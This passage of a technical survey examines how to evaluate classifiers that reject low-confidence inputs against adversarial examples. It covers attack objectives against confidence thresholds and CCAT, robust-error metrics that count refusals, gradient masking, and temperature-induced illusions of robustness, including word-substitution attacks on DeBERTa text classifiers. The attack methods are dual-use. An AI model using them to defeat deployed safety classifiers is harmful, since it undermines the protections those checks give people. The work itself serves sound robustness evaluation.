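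An attack needs the least adjustment against a defence with an extra class for rejection. The attacker maximises log pⱼ for each class j other than the true class and the rejection class. Pushing pⱼ towards 1 lowers the probabilities of both the true class and the rejection class, since all the probabilities sum to 1. The caveat about low thresholds applies here, because such a classifier accepts any input whose top class is not the rejection class. Suppose one altered photograph gets 0.45 for dog and 0.52 for rejection, while another gets 0.40 for dog and 0.30 for rejection, with the rest split between cat and ship. The first scores higher for dog but is rejected, while the second is wrongly accepted as a dog. Carlini and Wagner's margin ranks these two correctly, since it compares dog with the highest-scoring other class.

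Some defences multiply confidence by a second number. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) train an auxiliary output A(x), between 0 and 1, along with the classifier. The rejection score, called rectified confidence, is A(x) times the largest class probability. Training is meant to bring this score close to the probability of the true class, so a misclassified input with high softmax confidence can get a low score.

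Suppose the threshold on the product is 0.55. At one point within the budget, dog has a probability of 0.95 and A is 0.30, so the score is 0.285 and the classifier rejects the input. At another, dog has 0.70 and A is 0.80, which gives 0.56 and an accepted error. An attack on softmax confidence alone would choose the first. Chen and colleagues instead maximise

log [A(x + δ) · pⱼ(x + δ)] = log A(x + δ) + log pⱼ(x + δ)

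for each wrong class j, and keep the best result. The logarithm matters more here than in HCMOA. It turns the product into a sum, in which the gradient of each factor is divided by that factor, so the attack gives more weight to whichever is low. At the first point, raising A from 0.30 to 0.40 would increase the score by a third, while raising dog from 0.95 to 1 would add only about 5%. Since A never exceeds 1, a product above one half still implies that pⱼ is above one half, and a single search again covers every threshold from there upwards.

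Defences with several separate checks are harder to attack with one number. Chen and colleagues' own defence, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), runs a short PGD search on every input it receives, trying to move it away from the class the network has just predicted. If the prediction changes, the classifier rejects the input. Writing T(x) for the result of this search, an attacker needs the network to give the same wrong class at x + δ and at T(x + δ). Their joint attack maximises, for each wrong class j,

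log pⱼ(x + δ) + log pⱼ(T(x + δ))

The attack has to run the defence's search at each of its own steps, which on CIFAR-10 adds ten rounds of PGD per step. The search has no convenient derivative, so the attack runs it in full when evaluating the objective but treats it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient.

Chen and colleagues compared three attacks on CPR. One was AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that searches for wrong answers and ignores any rejection rule. The table gives the percentage of test images that withstood each attack when the underlying network had standard adversarial training, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

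| Dataset | AutoAttack | HCMOA | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.6 | 97.8 | 96.1 |
| SVHN | 64.2 | 57.5 | 56.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60.7 | 57.5 | 57.4 |

On the two colour datasets, most of the gain came from seeking high confidence, and the second term added less than one percentage point. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the defence's short search can hardly change the answer when the network is very confident in a wrong class. On MNIST, however, HCMOA did slightly worse than AutoAttack, and only the joint attack did better. An evaluator could not have known beforehand where the second term would matter.

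Even the joint objective only approximates the goal of passing both checks. Suppose one change gives class j probabilities of 0.99 and 0.45 at the two points, and another gives it 0.60 at both. The first has the higher sum of logarithms, because 0.99 × 0.45 is about 0.45 and 0.60 × 0.60 is 0.36. But another class may be ahead at the point where class j has 0.45, and the classifier would then reject the input. The second change certainly passes, and maximising the smaller of the two probabilities would select it.

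If the checks have different thresholds, as in *SafetyNet*'s combination of a detector and a confidence rule, the attacker also needs to know those thresholds. Raising one score may lower the other, and whether that helps the attacker depends on how far each score is from its threshold. The attacker could maximise the smallest of the gaps sᵢ − τᵢ, where sᵢ is the score on check i and τᵢ is its threshold, and would succeed when that gap reaches zero. With one score, a single search maximising m(x) worked for all thresholds above one half, but with two scores a single search no longer works for all thresholds.

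Against a detector that examines a network's internal behaviour, an attacker may do better to match the confidence of clean images than to exceed it. *ML-LOO* (2019) tested several detectors against Carlini and Wagner's attack at three settings: κ = 0, κ = 50, and a mixture in which κ was a random odd number from 1 to 29 for each image. The mixture was meant to give the adversarial images about the same spread of confidence as clean images. Three existing detectors failed to detect the mixed examples effectively, even though the attack was not optimised against their scores.

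## How is robust error counted when the classifier may refuse to answer?

A classifier that always answers is either right or wrong on each attacked image. A classifier with a threshold may also refuse to answer, and researchers have counted refusals in different ways. As a result, the same classifier under the same attack can have an error of 44%, 50% or 90%. The ten images below produce those three figures.

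| Number of images | Unaltered | Worst outcome the attacker can force within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | accepted, right | accepted, wrong |
| 4 | accepted, right | refused |
| 1 | refused | refused under every allowed change |
| 1 | accepted, right | accepted, right under every allowed change |

Let g(x) be the class the classifier outputs if it accepts x, and ⊥ if it refuses. An accepted error occurs when g(x) is neither the true class y nor ⊥.

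### Three counts of the same ten images

Stutz and colleagues proposed confidence-thresholded robust error, which divides the number of images with an accepted error by the number that can pass the threshold at all:

Σₙ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[g(xₙ + δ) ∉ {yₙ, ⊥}] ÷ Σₙ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[g(xₙ + δ) ≠ ⊥]

The four errors come from the first row of the table. The denominator excludes the image that the classifier always refuses, so the robust error is 4/9, or 44%. If τ is 0, the classifier never refuses, and the formula reduces to the standard robust error.

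Robust error with detection keeps every image in the denominator. As defined by Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, it is

(1/N) Σₙ max{ 1[g(xₙ) ≠ yₙ], max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[g(xₙ + δ) ∉ {yₙ, ⊥}] }

The first term adds any image whose unaltered version the classifier refuses or gets wrong, which brings the count to 5/10. Tramèr includes this term to rule out defences that refuse everything. Confidence-thresholded error has no such safeguard, so a classifier that always refuses nine of ten images and always gets the tenth right has a confidence-thresholded error of 0/1, but an error with detection of 9/10. A low confidence-thresholded error therefore means little unless the evaluator also sets how many unaltered images the classifier must accept.

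Chen and colleagues use the name "standard robust error" for a stricter count, in which any output other than the true class is an error:

(1/N) Σₙ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[g(xₙ + δ) ≠ yₙ]

The four images that the attacker can push into refusal now count as well, which gives 9/10.

For a given classifier, threshold and budget, the exact value of confidence-thresholded error is never higher than that of error with detection, which is never higher than that of the stricter count. Let a be the share of images with an accepted error, r the share that the classifier always refuses, and q the share that it refuses when clean and that the attacker cannot turn into accepted errors. Confidence-thresholded error is a/(1 − r), which lies between a and a + r. Error with detection is a + q, and q is at least r. These two measures therefore differ by at most q, so they are nearly equal for a classifier that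 refuses only 1% or 2% of clean images. Even for such a classifier, the stricter count can be much higher, because an attacker may be able to force refusals on almost every image.

In practice, Stutz and colleagues compute their measure from two versions of each image, the clean one and the most confident adversarial example they found. An image enters the denominator if the classifier accepts either version. Suppose a small change would make the classifier accept the refused image in the table and label it correctly. An attack that looks for wrong classes would probably miss this change, leaving the computed figure at 4/9 when the definition gives 4/10. The computed figure can therefore be too high even with a perfect attack, but it can be too low only if the attack misses accepted errors.

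### Setting the threshold from clean images

Stutz and colleagues use the last 1,000 test images to choose a confidence threshold τ that keeps at least 99% of those the network classifies correctly. They run the attacks on the first 1,000 test images. No adversarial example affects τ, and all the defences in a comparison reject about the same share of the images they classify correctly.

The resulting thresholds vary widely. On SVHN, τ was 0.60 for CCAT but 0.27 for a network trained only on adversarial examples. Applying 0.60 to both would have made the second network refuse more of its correct answers. On CIFAR-10, CCAT's threshold was 0.40, so the earlier caveat about thresholds below one half applies there.

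The threshold keeps 99% of correctly classified clean images because Stutz and colleagues consider it unacceptable to refuse a significant share of them. An ordinary MNIST network misclassifies only 0.4% of clean images, so refusing 5% of its correct answers would reject about twelve times as many images as it misclassifies. However, this strict setting makes the threshold depend on very few images. With about 900 correct answers among the 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images, it depends on roughly the nine least confident ones, and another sample could move it noticeably.

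Keeping only 95% raises τ and rejects up to four more right answers in every hundred. CCAT's error against the attacks used in training fell from 39.1% to 36.5% on SVHN and from 68.4% to 66.0% on CIFAR-10. Stutz and colleagues judged such gains too small to justify the extra refusals. The gain was much larger against some other attacks, with error falling from 23.0% to 11.1% when the attacker could alter only a handful of values in a CIFAR-10 image. A reader therefore needs to know the share of clean answers kept before comparing two defences.

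### False positive rates and areas under curves

Researchers who build detectors usually treat clean images as positives and adversarial examples as negatives. The true positive rate is the share of correctly classified clean images that the system accepts. The false positive rate is the share of successful adversarial examples that it accepts. Setting the true positive rate at 99% determines the threshold τ, and the false positive rate at that threshold measures how often successful adversarial examples evade detection.

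The false positive rate leaves out images that the network misclassifies before any attack. Suppose a network labels an unaltered photo of a dog "cat" with confidence 0.35 and refuses to answer. If an attacker raises that confidence to 0.90, the user receives a wrong answer that the threshold had blocked. Confidence-thresholded error includes such cases.

Leaving out clean errors favours networks that make many of them. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network had a lower false positive rate than CCAT, 47.6% against 59.9%, but the gap shrank from 12.3 percentage points to 5.7 when clean errors were also counted. The denominator can also differ from the usual definition. An undefended CIFAR-10 network had a false positive rate of 93.0% although its confidence-thresholded error was 100%, which suggests that Stutz and colleagues divided by all test images. Calculated that way, the false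 positive rate for the ten images in the table is 4/10.

Many detector papers instead report the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as τ varies. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen clean image scores higher than a randomly chosen adversarial example, with ties counting half. The separation scores that Pang, Du and colleagues report for reverse cross-entropy have the same interpretation.

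A classifier can have a high area under the ROC curve and still fail completely at the threshold it would use in practice. Suppose the least confident 2% of clean images score below every adversarial example, and the other 98% score above every one. The area is 0.98. But a threshold that keeps 99% of the clean images must fall within the lowest 2%, so the classifier accepts every adversarial example. Most of the area comes from thresholds that refuse too many clean images to be usable.

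The area can also hide how often attacks succeed, because it includes only adversarial examples that changed the answer. On MNIST, CCAT had a larger area than an adversarially trained network (0.99 versus 0.97) but also a higher false positive rate (6.9% versus 1.0%). Without a threshold, the attacks produced errors on 48.9% of images for CCAT and 7.2% for the other network. CCAT still had the larger area because its many low-confidence errors are easier to separate from clean images than the other network's rarer errors.

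Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot proposed success-failure curves with their MaxConfidence attack. For each confidence threshold, the curve plots the share of clean images that the classifier accepts and gets right against the share of attacked images that it accepts and gets wrong. The ten images give one point, with 90% success and 40% failure. Both shares are out of all images, so clean errors lower the success rate, and attacks that rarely succeed give a low failure rate. A reader can choose a tolerable loss of correct answers on clean images and find the corresponding failure rate. One set of attacks is enough to draw the curve for all thresholds above one half. However, the curve does not show that the attacker can also force refusals on four of the images.

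### Charging for refusals of small changes

Free refusals are hard to justify where each one interrupts a service. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving system that refuses a slightly altered speed-limit sign and needs a person to intervene. They argue that a classifier should answer correctly after small changes where this is possible, while refusing a heavily altered image may be its best option. Their robust error curve separates the two cases with a number α between 0 and 1:

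R(α) = (1/N) Σₙ max{ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ αε of 1[g(xₙ + δ) ≠ yₙ], max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[g(xₙ + δ) ∉ {yₙ, ⊥}] }

In the robust error R(α), refusals and wrong answers both count as errors for perturbations up to size αε. For perturbations between αε and ε, only wrong answers count. R(0) is therefore robust error with detection, and R(1) is the strict standard robust error. For a classifier that never refuses, R(α) is the same for every α.

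Suppose the four images that the attacker can push into refusal require changes of at least 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% of the budget. The curve starts at 50% and rises by ten percentage points at each of those values, ending at 90%. An evaluator measures the curve by running the inner attack within αε and the outer attack within ε.

The total robust loss turns the curve into one number by putting a price ℓ(r) on refusing an image after a change of size r. The price is 1 for a clean image and never rises as the change grows. For each image, the attacker chooses whichever outcome costs more:

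L = (1/N) Σₙ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of max{ 1[g(xₙ + δ) ∉ {yₙ, ⊥}], 1[g(xₙ + δ) = ⊥] · ℓ(‖δ‖) }

Chen and colleagues use two kinds of penalty for refusing a perturbed image. The step penalty is 1 for changes up to α₀ε and 0 beyond that, so the loss equals R(α₀). The ramp penalty is (1 − r/ε)ᵗ, which falls gradually to 0 at the full budget. For an image refused after a change of 30% of the budget, the ramp penalty is 0.70 at t = 1 but only 0.24 at t = 4. The ten images have the following losses.

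| Price of a refusal | Total robust loss |
|---|---|
| Step, α₀ = 0 | 0.50 |
| Step, α₀ = 0.1 | 0.60 |
| Ramp, t = 4 | 0.59 |
| Ramp, t = 2 | 0.65 |
| Ramp, t = 1 | 0.71 |

Chen and colleagues prove that, for suitable prices, the loss is a weighted average of the curve. For a ramp it is

L = ∫₀¹ R(α) · t(1 − α)ᵗ⁻¹ dα

At t = 1 every part of the curve has equal weight, so the loss for the ten images is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.71. At t = 4, half the weight falls on changes smaller than about 16% of the budget. Anyone with the full curve can therefore calculate the loss under their own penalty for refusing, without attacking the classifier again.

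The penalty for refusing can determine which defence looks better. On MNIST, adding consistency-based rejection to an adversarially trained network gave a lower loss than adding a confidence threshold when only refusals of clean inputs were penalised (0.039 against 0.084). With a ramp at t = 2, it gave a higher loss (0.133 against 0.097). No single penalty suits every application, which is a good reason to publish the curve.

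A small increase in α can greatly raise CCAT's error. On MNIST with a budget of 0.4, the error was 24.5% at α = 0 and 99.4% at α = 0.05, where refusals count as errors only for changes up to 0.02. The lower figure is relevant to a user who can easily pass refused images to a person, and the higher one to a user who needs an answer.

### Pooling attacks image by image

In per-example worst-case scoring, the evaluator pools the results of all attacks and restarts and keeps the most harmful one for each image. Suppose one attack succeeds on images 1, 2 and 3 out of ten, and another succeeds on images 3, 4 and 5. Each attack gives an error rate of 30%, so their average is also 30%. But an attacker who tries both can succeed on five images, so the relevant error is 50%.

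Stutz and colleagues pooled seven attacks with 84 restarts in total and ranked the results by confidence, or by the detector's own score where a defence used one. Chen and colleagues counted an image as broken if any attack in their collection achieved its goal. This rule also works for defences with several checks, where no single score determines acceptance.

Pooling attack runs mattered more for CCAT than for adversarial training. On SVHN, the best single run against CCAT produced an error of 23.6%, and the pool 39.1%. For an adversarially trained network, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Relying on the best single run would have made CCAT's advantage 28.5 percentage points instead of 16.9. Stutz and colleagues interpret the large gap between CCAT's two figures as evidence that it is harder to attack. The gap is also a reason to suspect that more runs would have found more errors, since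 none of the other runs exceeded 14% alone, yet together they added 15.5 points to the pooled error.

The same reasoning applies to an attacker who can choose among several kinds of change. On SVHN, CCAT's highest error against any single kind of unseen attack was 53.1%, but its error with the unseen attacks pooled was 61.1%.

### Which published figures can be compared?

Papers use the name "robust error" for different measures. Stutz and colleagues calculate standard robust error without a threshold, whereas Chen and colleagues keep the threshold and count refusals as errors. For the same network and budget, the error with the threshold can never be lower than the error without it, because an altered image that produces a wrong answer without the threshold produces either a wrong answer or a refusal with it. For the ten images, the error with the threshold is 9/10. The error without it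 could be anywhere from 4/10 to 9/10, depending on which answers the network would have given instead of refusing.

The standard robust error of a classifier that never refuses can be compared with another classifier's error with detection if the dataset, the budget and the strength of the attacks match. This comparison gives no penalty for refusing altered images. Total robust losses are comparable only if they use the same penalty for refusals. An area under an ROC curve cannot be converted into any of these errors, because it does not specify how many adversarial examples pass at a particular threshold. A false positive rate is closer to confidence-thresholded error, but the reader also needs the clean error and the denominator. Differences of less than a percentage point deserve little weight, since the CCAT paper gives its own pooled SVHN error as 39.1% in the main results and 38.5%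 in the breakdown by attack.

Confidence-thresholded error and error with detection are close enough to compare when the classifier accepts nearly all clean images. Stutz and colleagues evaluated CCAT when they introduced it in 2020, and Chen and colleagues evaluated it again in 2023. Their settings were most similar on MNIST, where both used an L∞ budget of 0.3 and accepted about 99% of correct predictions. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues used a slightly larger budget (8/255 instead of 0.03), which tends to raise the error, but accepted only 95% of correct predictions, which tends to lower it. Small differences on those datasets are therefore hard to interpret.

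On MNIST, CCAT's error was 7.4% in the first evaluation and 16.8% in the second. CCAT refused 1.82% of clean images in the second evaluation, so the different way of counting error can explain less than two percentage points of the difference. Most of the rest must come from the attacks or from differences between the trained networks.

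## Why can an attack fail although confident errors exist?

PGD can stop at a confidence far below m(x), the highest probability that any wrong class can reach within the budget. If it stops below the threshold, the evaluator counts the image as defended, even though an accepted error may exist. Researchers call it gradient masking when adversarial examples exist but the gradients do not lead the attack to them. Training for low confidence makes gradient masking more likely because it flattens the surface the attack climbs.

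### Plateaus and narrow peaks

PGD chooses each step using only the gradient at its current point. Stutz and colleagues note that CCAT's steep fade makes the network's prediction almost flat near the edge of the budget. PGD does not move where the prediction is perfectly flat, because the gradient there is zero. Where it is nearly flat, a version of PGD that uses only the signs of the gradient still takes full steps, but their direction depends on small local variations in the prediction, which may be unrelated to where the confident errors are.

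Suppose an attacker may only brighten every pixel of an image by the same amount, up to 0.03. The model gives a wrong class a probability of 0.10 at every brightness increase except those between 0.006 and 0.014, where the probability rises steadily to 0.90 at 0.010 and then falls back. A search that follows the slope gets stuck if it starts at 0.020, because the probability is flat there, but if it starts at 0.008 it climbs towards the peak. Trying increases at random would also work, because the peak covers about a quarter of the range.

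Random trials have almost no chance of finding a confident error when the attacker can change every value separately. If a region of confident errors covered half of the allowed range for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, it would fill only 1/2³⁰⁷² of the space, a decimal with more than 900 zeros after the point. The attacker therefore needs some signal that guides the search towards the region from a distance.

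### What the logarithm repairs

The gradient of a wrong class's probability with respect to a pixel x can vanish for two different reasons, which the chain rule separates:

∂pₖ/∂x = pₖ · (∂zₖ/∂x − Σⱼ pⱼ ∂zⱼ/∂x)

The factor pₖ comes from softmax. The bracket describes how far the pixel moves the logit of class k relative to the probability-weighted average logit. Taking the logarithm removes pₖ and leaves the bracket unchanged.

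Maximising pₖ directly can fail on a clean image that the network classifies confidently, because the gradient of pₖ is tiny there. If the true class leads class k by 10 logits, pₖ is at most 0.00005. If it leads by more than about 104, both pₖ and its gradient round to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient of ln pₖ keeps its full size, provided that the program computes the logarithm directly from the logits rather than from a probability that has already rounded to zero. The cross-entropy attack's gradient also shrinks at such points, in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the true class.

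On CCAT's plateau, pₖ is about 0.1 and does little harm. The bracket is small there because the pixels hardly change any logit relative to the others, and taking the logarithm does not change that. An attack that uses log-probabilities can therefore move away from a confidently classified image more reliably but still fail on the plateau beyond it. The logarithm would matter even less in the attack by Stutz and colleagues, because their code takes the sign of each gradient before averaging it with earlier ones.

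### Overshooting the peak

A search that has reached the slope of a peak can still step over the top. In the brightness example, the probability is 0.50 at a setting of 0.008. A step of 0.004 takes the search past the peak to 0.012, where the probability is also 0.50. The gradient there points back, so the search alternates between the two settings. Both probabilities are below the threshold of 0.6, so the defence rejects both inputs.

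Backtracking prevents this by testing each step before taking it, which requires one extra evaluation of the network per step. If the step raises the objective, the attack keeps it. Otherwise the attack stays where it is and reduces the step size. Stutz and colleagues divide the step size by 1.1 after each failure. In the example without momentum, three reductions bring the probability to 0.63, which passes the threshold.

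An attack can also fail because its search accepts only improvements, so it cannot cross a dip to reach a higher peak. On a flat stretch no step is an improvement, so the step size keeps shrinking. After 24 failures it is about a tenth of what it was, and the search never increases it again.

Momentum is meant to steady the attack's direction. Each step combines 90% of the previous direction with 10% of the new gradient's signs, so a single local fluctuation in the gradient cannot reverse it. The initial step size also matters. Stutz and colleagues used 0.05 for the cross-entropy attack and 0.001 for the attack on confidence. On SVHN, a full step of 0.05 would exceed the entire budget of 0.03.

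No step size suits every image, since one peak may be too narrow for large steps and another too far away for small ones. Chen and colleagues ran each of their attacks on every image with several settings. Trying several step sizes this way takes a full run for each, but the evaluator doesn't have to guess the shape of the surface.

### What longer searches found on SVHN

Stutz and colleagues varied the parts of their attack one at a time. The table shows the confidence-thresholded error on SVHN for a single run that maximises confidence. Runs without backtracking got 50% more steps to equalise the computation.

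| Start | Momentum | Backtracking | Steps | CCAT | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | yes | yes | 40 | 4.0% | 38.4% |
| Original image | yes | yes | 200 | 5.0% | 46.2% |
| Original image | yes | yes | 1,000 | 22.8% | 49.9% |
| Original image | yes | yes | 2,000 | 23.3% | 50.1% |
| Random point | yes | yes | 2,000 | 5.2% | 51.8% |
| Original image | yes | no | 300 | 2.6% | 38.1% |
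| Original image | no | no | 300 | 2.6% | 30.8% |

An error of 2.6% means the search found almost nothing. This network's error was also 2.6% under the cross-entropy attack, with a false positive rate of 0.0%, so the errors apparently come from clean images that the network already misclassifies.

Against CCAT, the number of attack steps mattered most. An evaluator who compared 40 steps with 200 would have seen the error rise by one percentage point and might have concluded that the search was finished, but going to 1,000 steps more than quadrupled the error. On MNIST, the error rose from 0.2% at 40 steps to 4.6% at 1,000.

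Stutz and colleagues call backtracking essential, but their experiment only partly supports this. With about the same computation, backtracking raised the error from 2.6% to 5.0%. The large increase came at 1,000 steps, but they ran the attack without backtracking for at most 300, so the two versions can't be compared at that length. On SVHN, momentum didn't change CCAT's error, although it raised the adversarially trained network's error by about seven points.

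### Starting points and restarts

Starting PGD from the unaltered image worked far better than starting from a random perturbation against CCAT, but slightly worse against adversarial training. This may be because CCAT's training target is already close to uniform once a perturbation uses more than a fifth of the budget, as four in five random starts do. PGD then probably begins where the probabilities barely change. Near the original image they still change quickly, which gives PGD a gradient to follow.

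A random start can still lead to a confident error by luck, and restarts give the attacker more chances. If one start in 20 leads to a confident error on a given image, ten restarts find one with a probability of 40%, and 50 restarts with 92%. If only one start in 100 does, the probabilities are 10% and 39%.

Stutz and colleagues' 84 runs on SVHN show how much a search can depend on such chances. Against the adversarially trained network, the five best runs reached errors between 51.4% and 52.1%, and all 84 runs pooled reached 56.0%. Against CCAT, the best run, which took 1,000 steps starting from the original image, reached 23.6%. The next four reached only 12.5% to 13.7%, while the pooled runs reached 39.1%.

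Running a separate search for each wrong class helps for a related reason. When all ten probabilities are close to 0.1, tiny differences determine which wrong class an untargeted search makes more likely, and the search may keep changing its target, whereas a targeted search keeps the same one. Targeting also lets the attacker make better use of the original image, which is the best starting point. With ten classes, the attacker can run nine different searches from that image, but only one if the attack is untargeted and has no randomness.

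### Attacks without gradients

Gradient-free attacks still work where a gradient is missing or has rounded to zero. But on a plateau they have the same difficulty as PGD, because nearly all the changes they try give the same output. CCAT's error on SVHN was 6.4% under Stutz and colleagues' gradient-free attacks together, and 38.5% under the gradient attack on confidence.

They did better in other settings, reaching an error of roughly 87% on CIFAR-10. That figure must refer to the doubled L∞ budget of 0.06, since the pooled error at 0.03 was only 68.4%. On MNIST, when the attacker could change 15 pixels by any amount, they produced an error of 12.8%, compared with only 3.3% for the gradient attack on confidence. Stutz and colleagues remark that PGD seems to get stuck easily under this kind of limit. *New CleverHans Feature* recommends a similar mixture for MNIST: a short PGD attack with large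 steps, a long one with smaller steps, and random noise to guard against gradient masking. The mixture was slightly stronger than the long attack alone, and adding restarts made it stronger still.

### Flattening that removes no adversarial example

CCAT changes what the network computes, so its low confidence may reflect a real absence of confident errors on some images. A designer can also produce low confidence with no such change, by dividing all logits by a number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax:

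pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Dividing the logits by a positive temperature T keeps them in the same order, so every prediction stays the same and every adversarial example remains adversarial. With two classes and a logit gap of 4, confidence is 0.98 at T = 1. At T = 1,000, the gap shrinks to 0.004 and confidence falls to 0.501.

Raising the softmax temperature T does not make a confidence threshold more effective, because a threshold set from clean images falls along with the confidences. With two classes and T = 1, a threshold of τ = 0.6 accepts every input with a logit gap of at least 0.405. At T = 1,000, a threshold of about 0.5001 accepts the same inputs, including the same errors.

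The attacker's search can still become harder. Suppose changing one word in a text reduces the gap from 4 to 3. At T = 1, confidence falls from 0.982 to 0.953, so the attacker can see that the change helped. At T = 1,000, it falls only from 0.50100 to 0.50075. At T = 0.1, the gaps become 40 and 30, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds both confidences to exactly 1, so the attacker sees no effect.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, using language models trained to classify texts. Their main results are for DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of film reviews with two classes. They used a high temperature to make one copy of the model underconfident, with an average confidence of 50.00007%, and a low temperature to make another overconfident, averaging 99.98%. The unmodified model averaged 97.1%. All three classified 89.0%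 of the clean reviews correctly.

They attacked each copy with three methods that replace words (BAE, TextFooler and PWWS) and one that alters characters (DeepWordBug). Then, acting as the attacker, they corrected the temperature in two ways. Calibration picks the temperature at which the model's probabilities best fit the labels of clean validation texts. Temperature search, which takes more computation, runs DeepWordBug on validation texts and picks the temperature at which the attack is most successful. In both cases the attacker uses the corrected copy only to create adversarial texts, then submits them to the original model. The table gives the original model's accuracy in per cent, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

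| Model and attacker's correction | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| Underconfident, no correction | 31.2 | 21.0 | 25.2 | 32.2 |
| Underconfident, calibration | 31.5 | 21.9 | 27.6 | 31.5 |
| Underconfident, temperature search | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| Overconfident, no correction | 37.7 | 54.4 | 59.3 | 65.6 |
| Overconfident, calibration | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.5 | 21.6 |
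| Overconfident, temperature search | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.9 | 21.1 |

Overconfidence made the model look more than three times as robust against DeepWordBug, and simple calibration removed nearly all of the gain. Underconfidence had a smaller effect, but calibration did not undo it. Raina and colleagues suggest that their optimiser had trouble finding the right correction, which in this case lies in the narrow range between 0 and 1. The temperature search brought accuracy down to 22.0%.

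Rounding may explain part of the underconfident result. An average confidence of 50.00007% is only 0.0000007 above one half. If the model used 32-bit arithmetic, it could represent only about a dozen distinct values in that interval, so many different edits to a review would appear to have the same effect.

The same illusion of robustness can arise by accident. A training method that normalises gradients produced a model with an average confidence of 99.97%. Its accuracy under DeepWordBug was 66.7%, but fell to 22.9% after calibration. Other gains were real. When Raina and colleagues trained with a temperature of 200, accuracy under the same attack, measured after calibration, rose from 21.1% to 35.2%. Their classifiers never refuse to answer, so the experiment is evidence about failed searches but does not directly test a confidence threshold.

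### Losses that ignore scale

An attacker can also choose a loss that temperature does not affect. The difference of logits ratio, or DLR, divides the attacker's margin by the distance between the largest and the third-largest logit:

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

For the cat photograph with logits 3, 1 and 0, the loss is −(3 − 1)/(3 − 0), or −0.67. Dividing the logits by 1,000 divides both the numerator and the denominator by 1,000, so the loss stays at −0.67, whereas cross-entropy would rise from 0.17 to 1.10. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the loss either. The loss needs at least three classes, so it would not have worked on the film reviews.

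DLR is one of the losses in Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and is part of AutoAttack. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (April 2026), Al-Najjar and Jelasity use cross-entropy for a short opening phase, where they consider it better, and DLR afterwards. An extended version adds a few early steps that push each image away from its tenth most probable class. The table gives the accuracy left after attack, in per cent, for robust networks of one design under an L∞ budget of 8/255.

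| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Seconds on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.3 | 44.1 | 68.3 | 272 |
| DLR | 68.2 | 39.6 | 66.2 | 276 |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.7 | 39.0 | 65.1 | 276 |
| Extended version | 67.4 | 38.9 | 64.7 | 275 |
| Separate DLR runs for several target classes | 67.3 | 38.8 | 64.0 | 1,938 |

The extended attack came within 0.7 points of the targeted runs in about a seventh of the time. Reversing the order of its two losses made the attack weaker than DLR alone. Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested classifiers that always answer, where any wrong class counts as a success for the attack.

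Ignoring scale is also a drawback when the defence uses a confidence threshold. Suppose one altered cat photograph has logits of 10 for dog, 5 for ship and 0 for cat, and another has 0.010, 0.005 and 0. DLR is exactly 1 for both, but the classifier accepts the first, with a confidence of 0.99, and rejects the second, with a confidence of 0.34. DLR alone therefore does not reward leaving CCAT's plateau, though an attacker could reasonably use it to reach a wrong class and then switch to maximising that class's log-probability.

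### Signs of a failed search

An attack's results can show that it missed the maximum, even when the true error is unknown. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so the measured error can fall as the budget grows only if the search failed. On MNIST, with no confidence threshold, the gradient attack on confidence made the CCAT network misclassify 5.5% of images at an L2 budget of 1.5 but only 4.9% at a budget of 3.

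At any threshold above one half, an attack with a different aim also cannot find more accepted errors than a perfect attack on confidence. Yet Stutz and colleagues' results for an adversarially trained MNIST network include a case where another attack found more than the attack on confidence did. The table gives the network's confidence-thresholded error under L2 attacks.

| Attack | Budget 1.5 | Budget 3 |
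|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack on confidence | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Gradient attack on cross-entropy | 2.0% | 11.5% |
| Gradient-free attacks, pooled | 0.8% | 80.1% |

At the larger budget, the attack with the right objective missed nearly all of the errors that the gradient-free attacks found. Similarly, *New CleverHans Feature* notes that a network probably suffers from gradient masking if it withstands gradient attacks but fails against adversarial examples made on other networks. For classifiers with extreme confidence, Raina and colleagues suggest repeating the attack at other temperatures. If the measured robustness falls, the earlier attack had missed errors.

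Other signs are less conclusive. For example, the gap between the best run against CCAT and the whole pool of attacks doesn't show how many errors remain unfound. If the error stops rising with extra steps, that is reassuring only about that kind of search. When the search started from the original image, CCAT's SVHN error stayed at about 23% between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, but the pool reached 39.1%. An evaluator can also plot the objective step by step for individual images. When Stutz and colleagues did this for five SVHN images, the objective oscillated if the attack lacked momentum and backtracking, and it ended lower than it did with them.

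The gradient attack on confidence found an error of only 0.2% for CCAT on MNIST at both L2 budgets. This is very weak evidence of robustness, because the same attack also found 0.2% on a network where at least 80% of images had accepted errors. The gradient-free attacks found no more than 0.2% for CCAT, which is better evidence. However, on SVHN under the L∞ budget, they missed most of the errors that the gradient attack found.

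## Do other ways of rejecting adversarial inputs hold up better?

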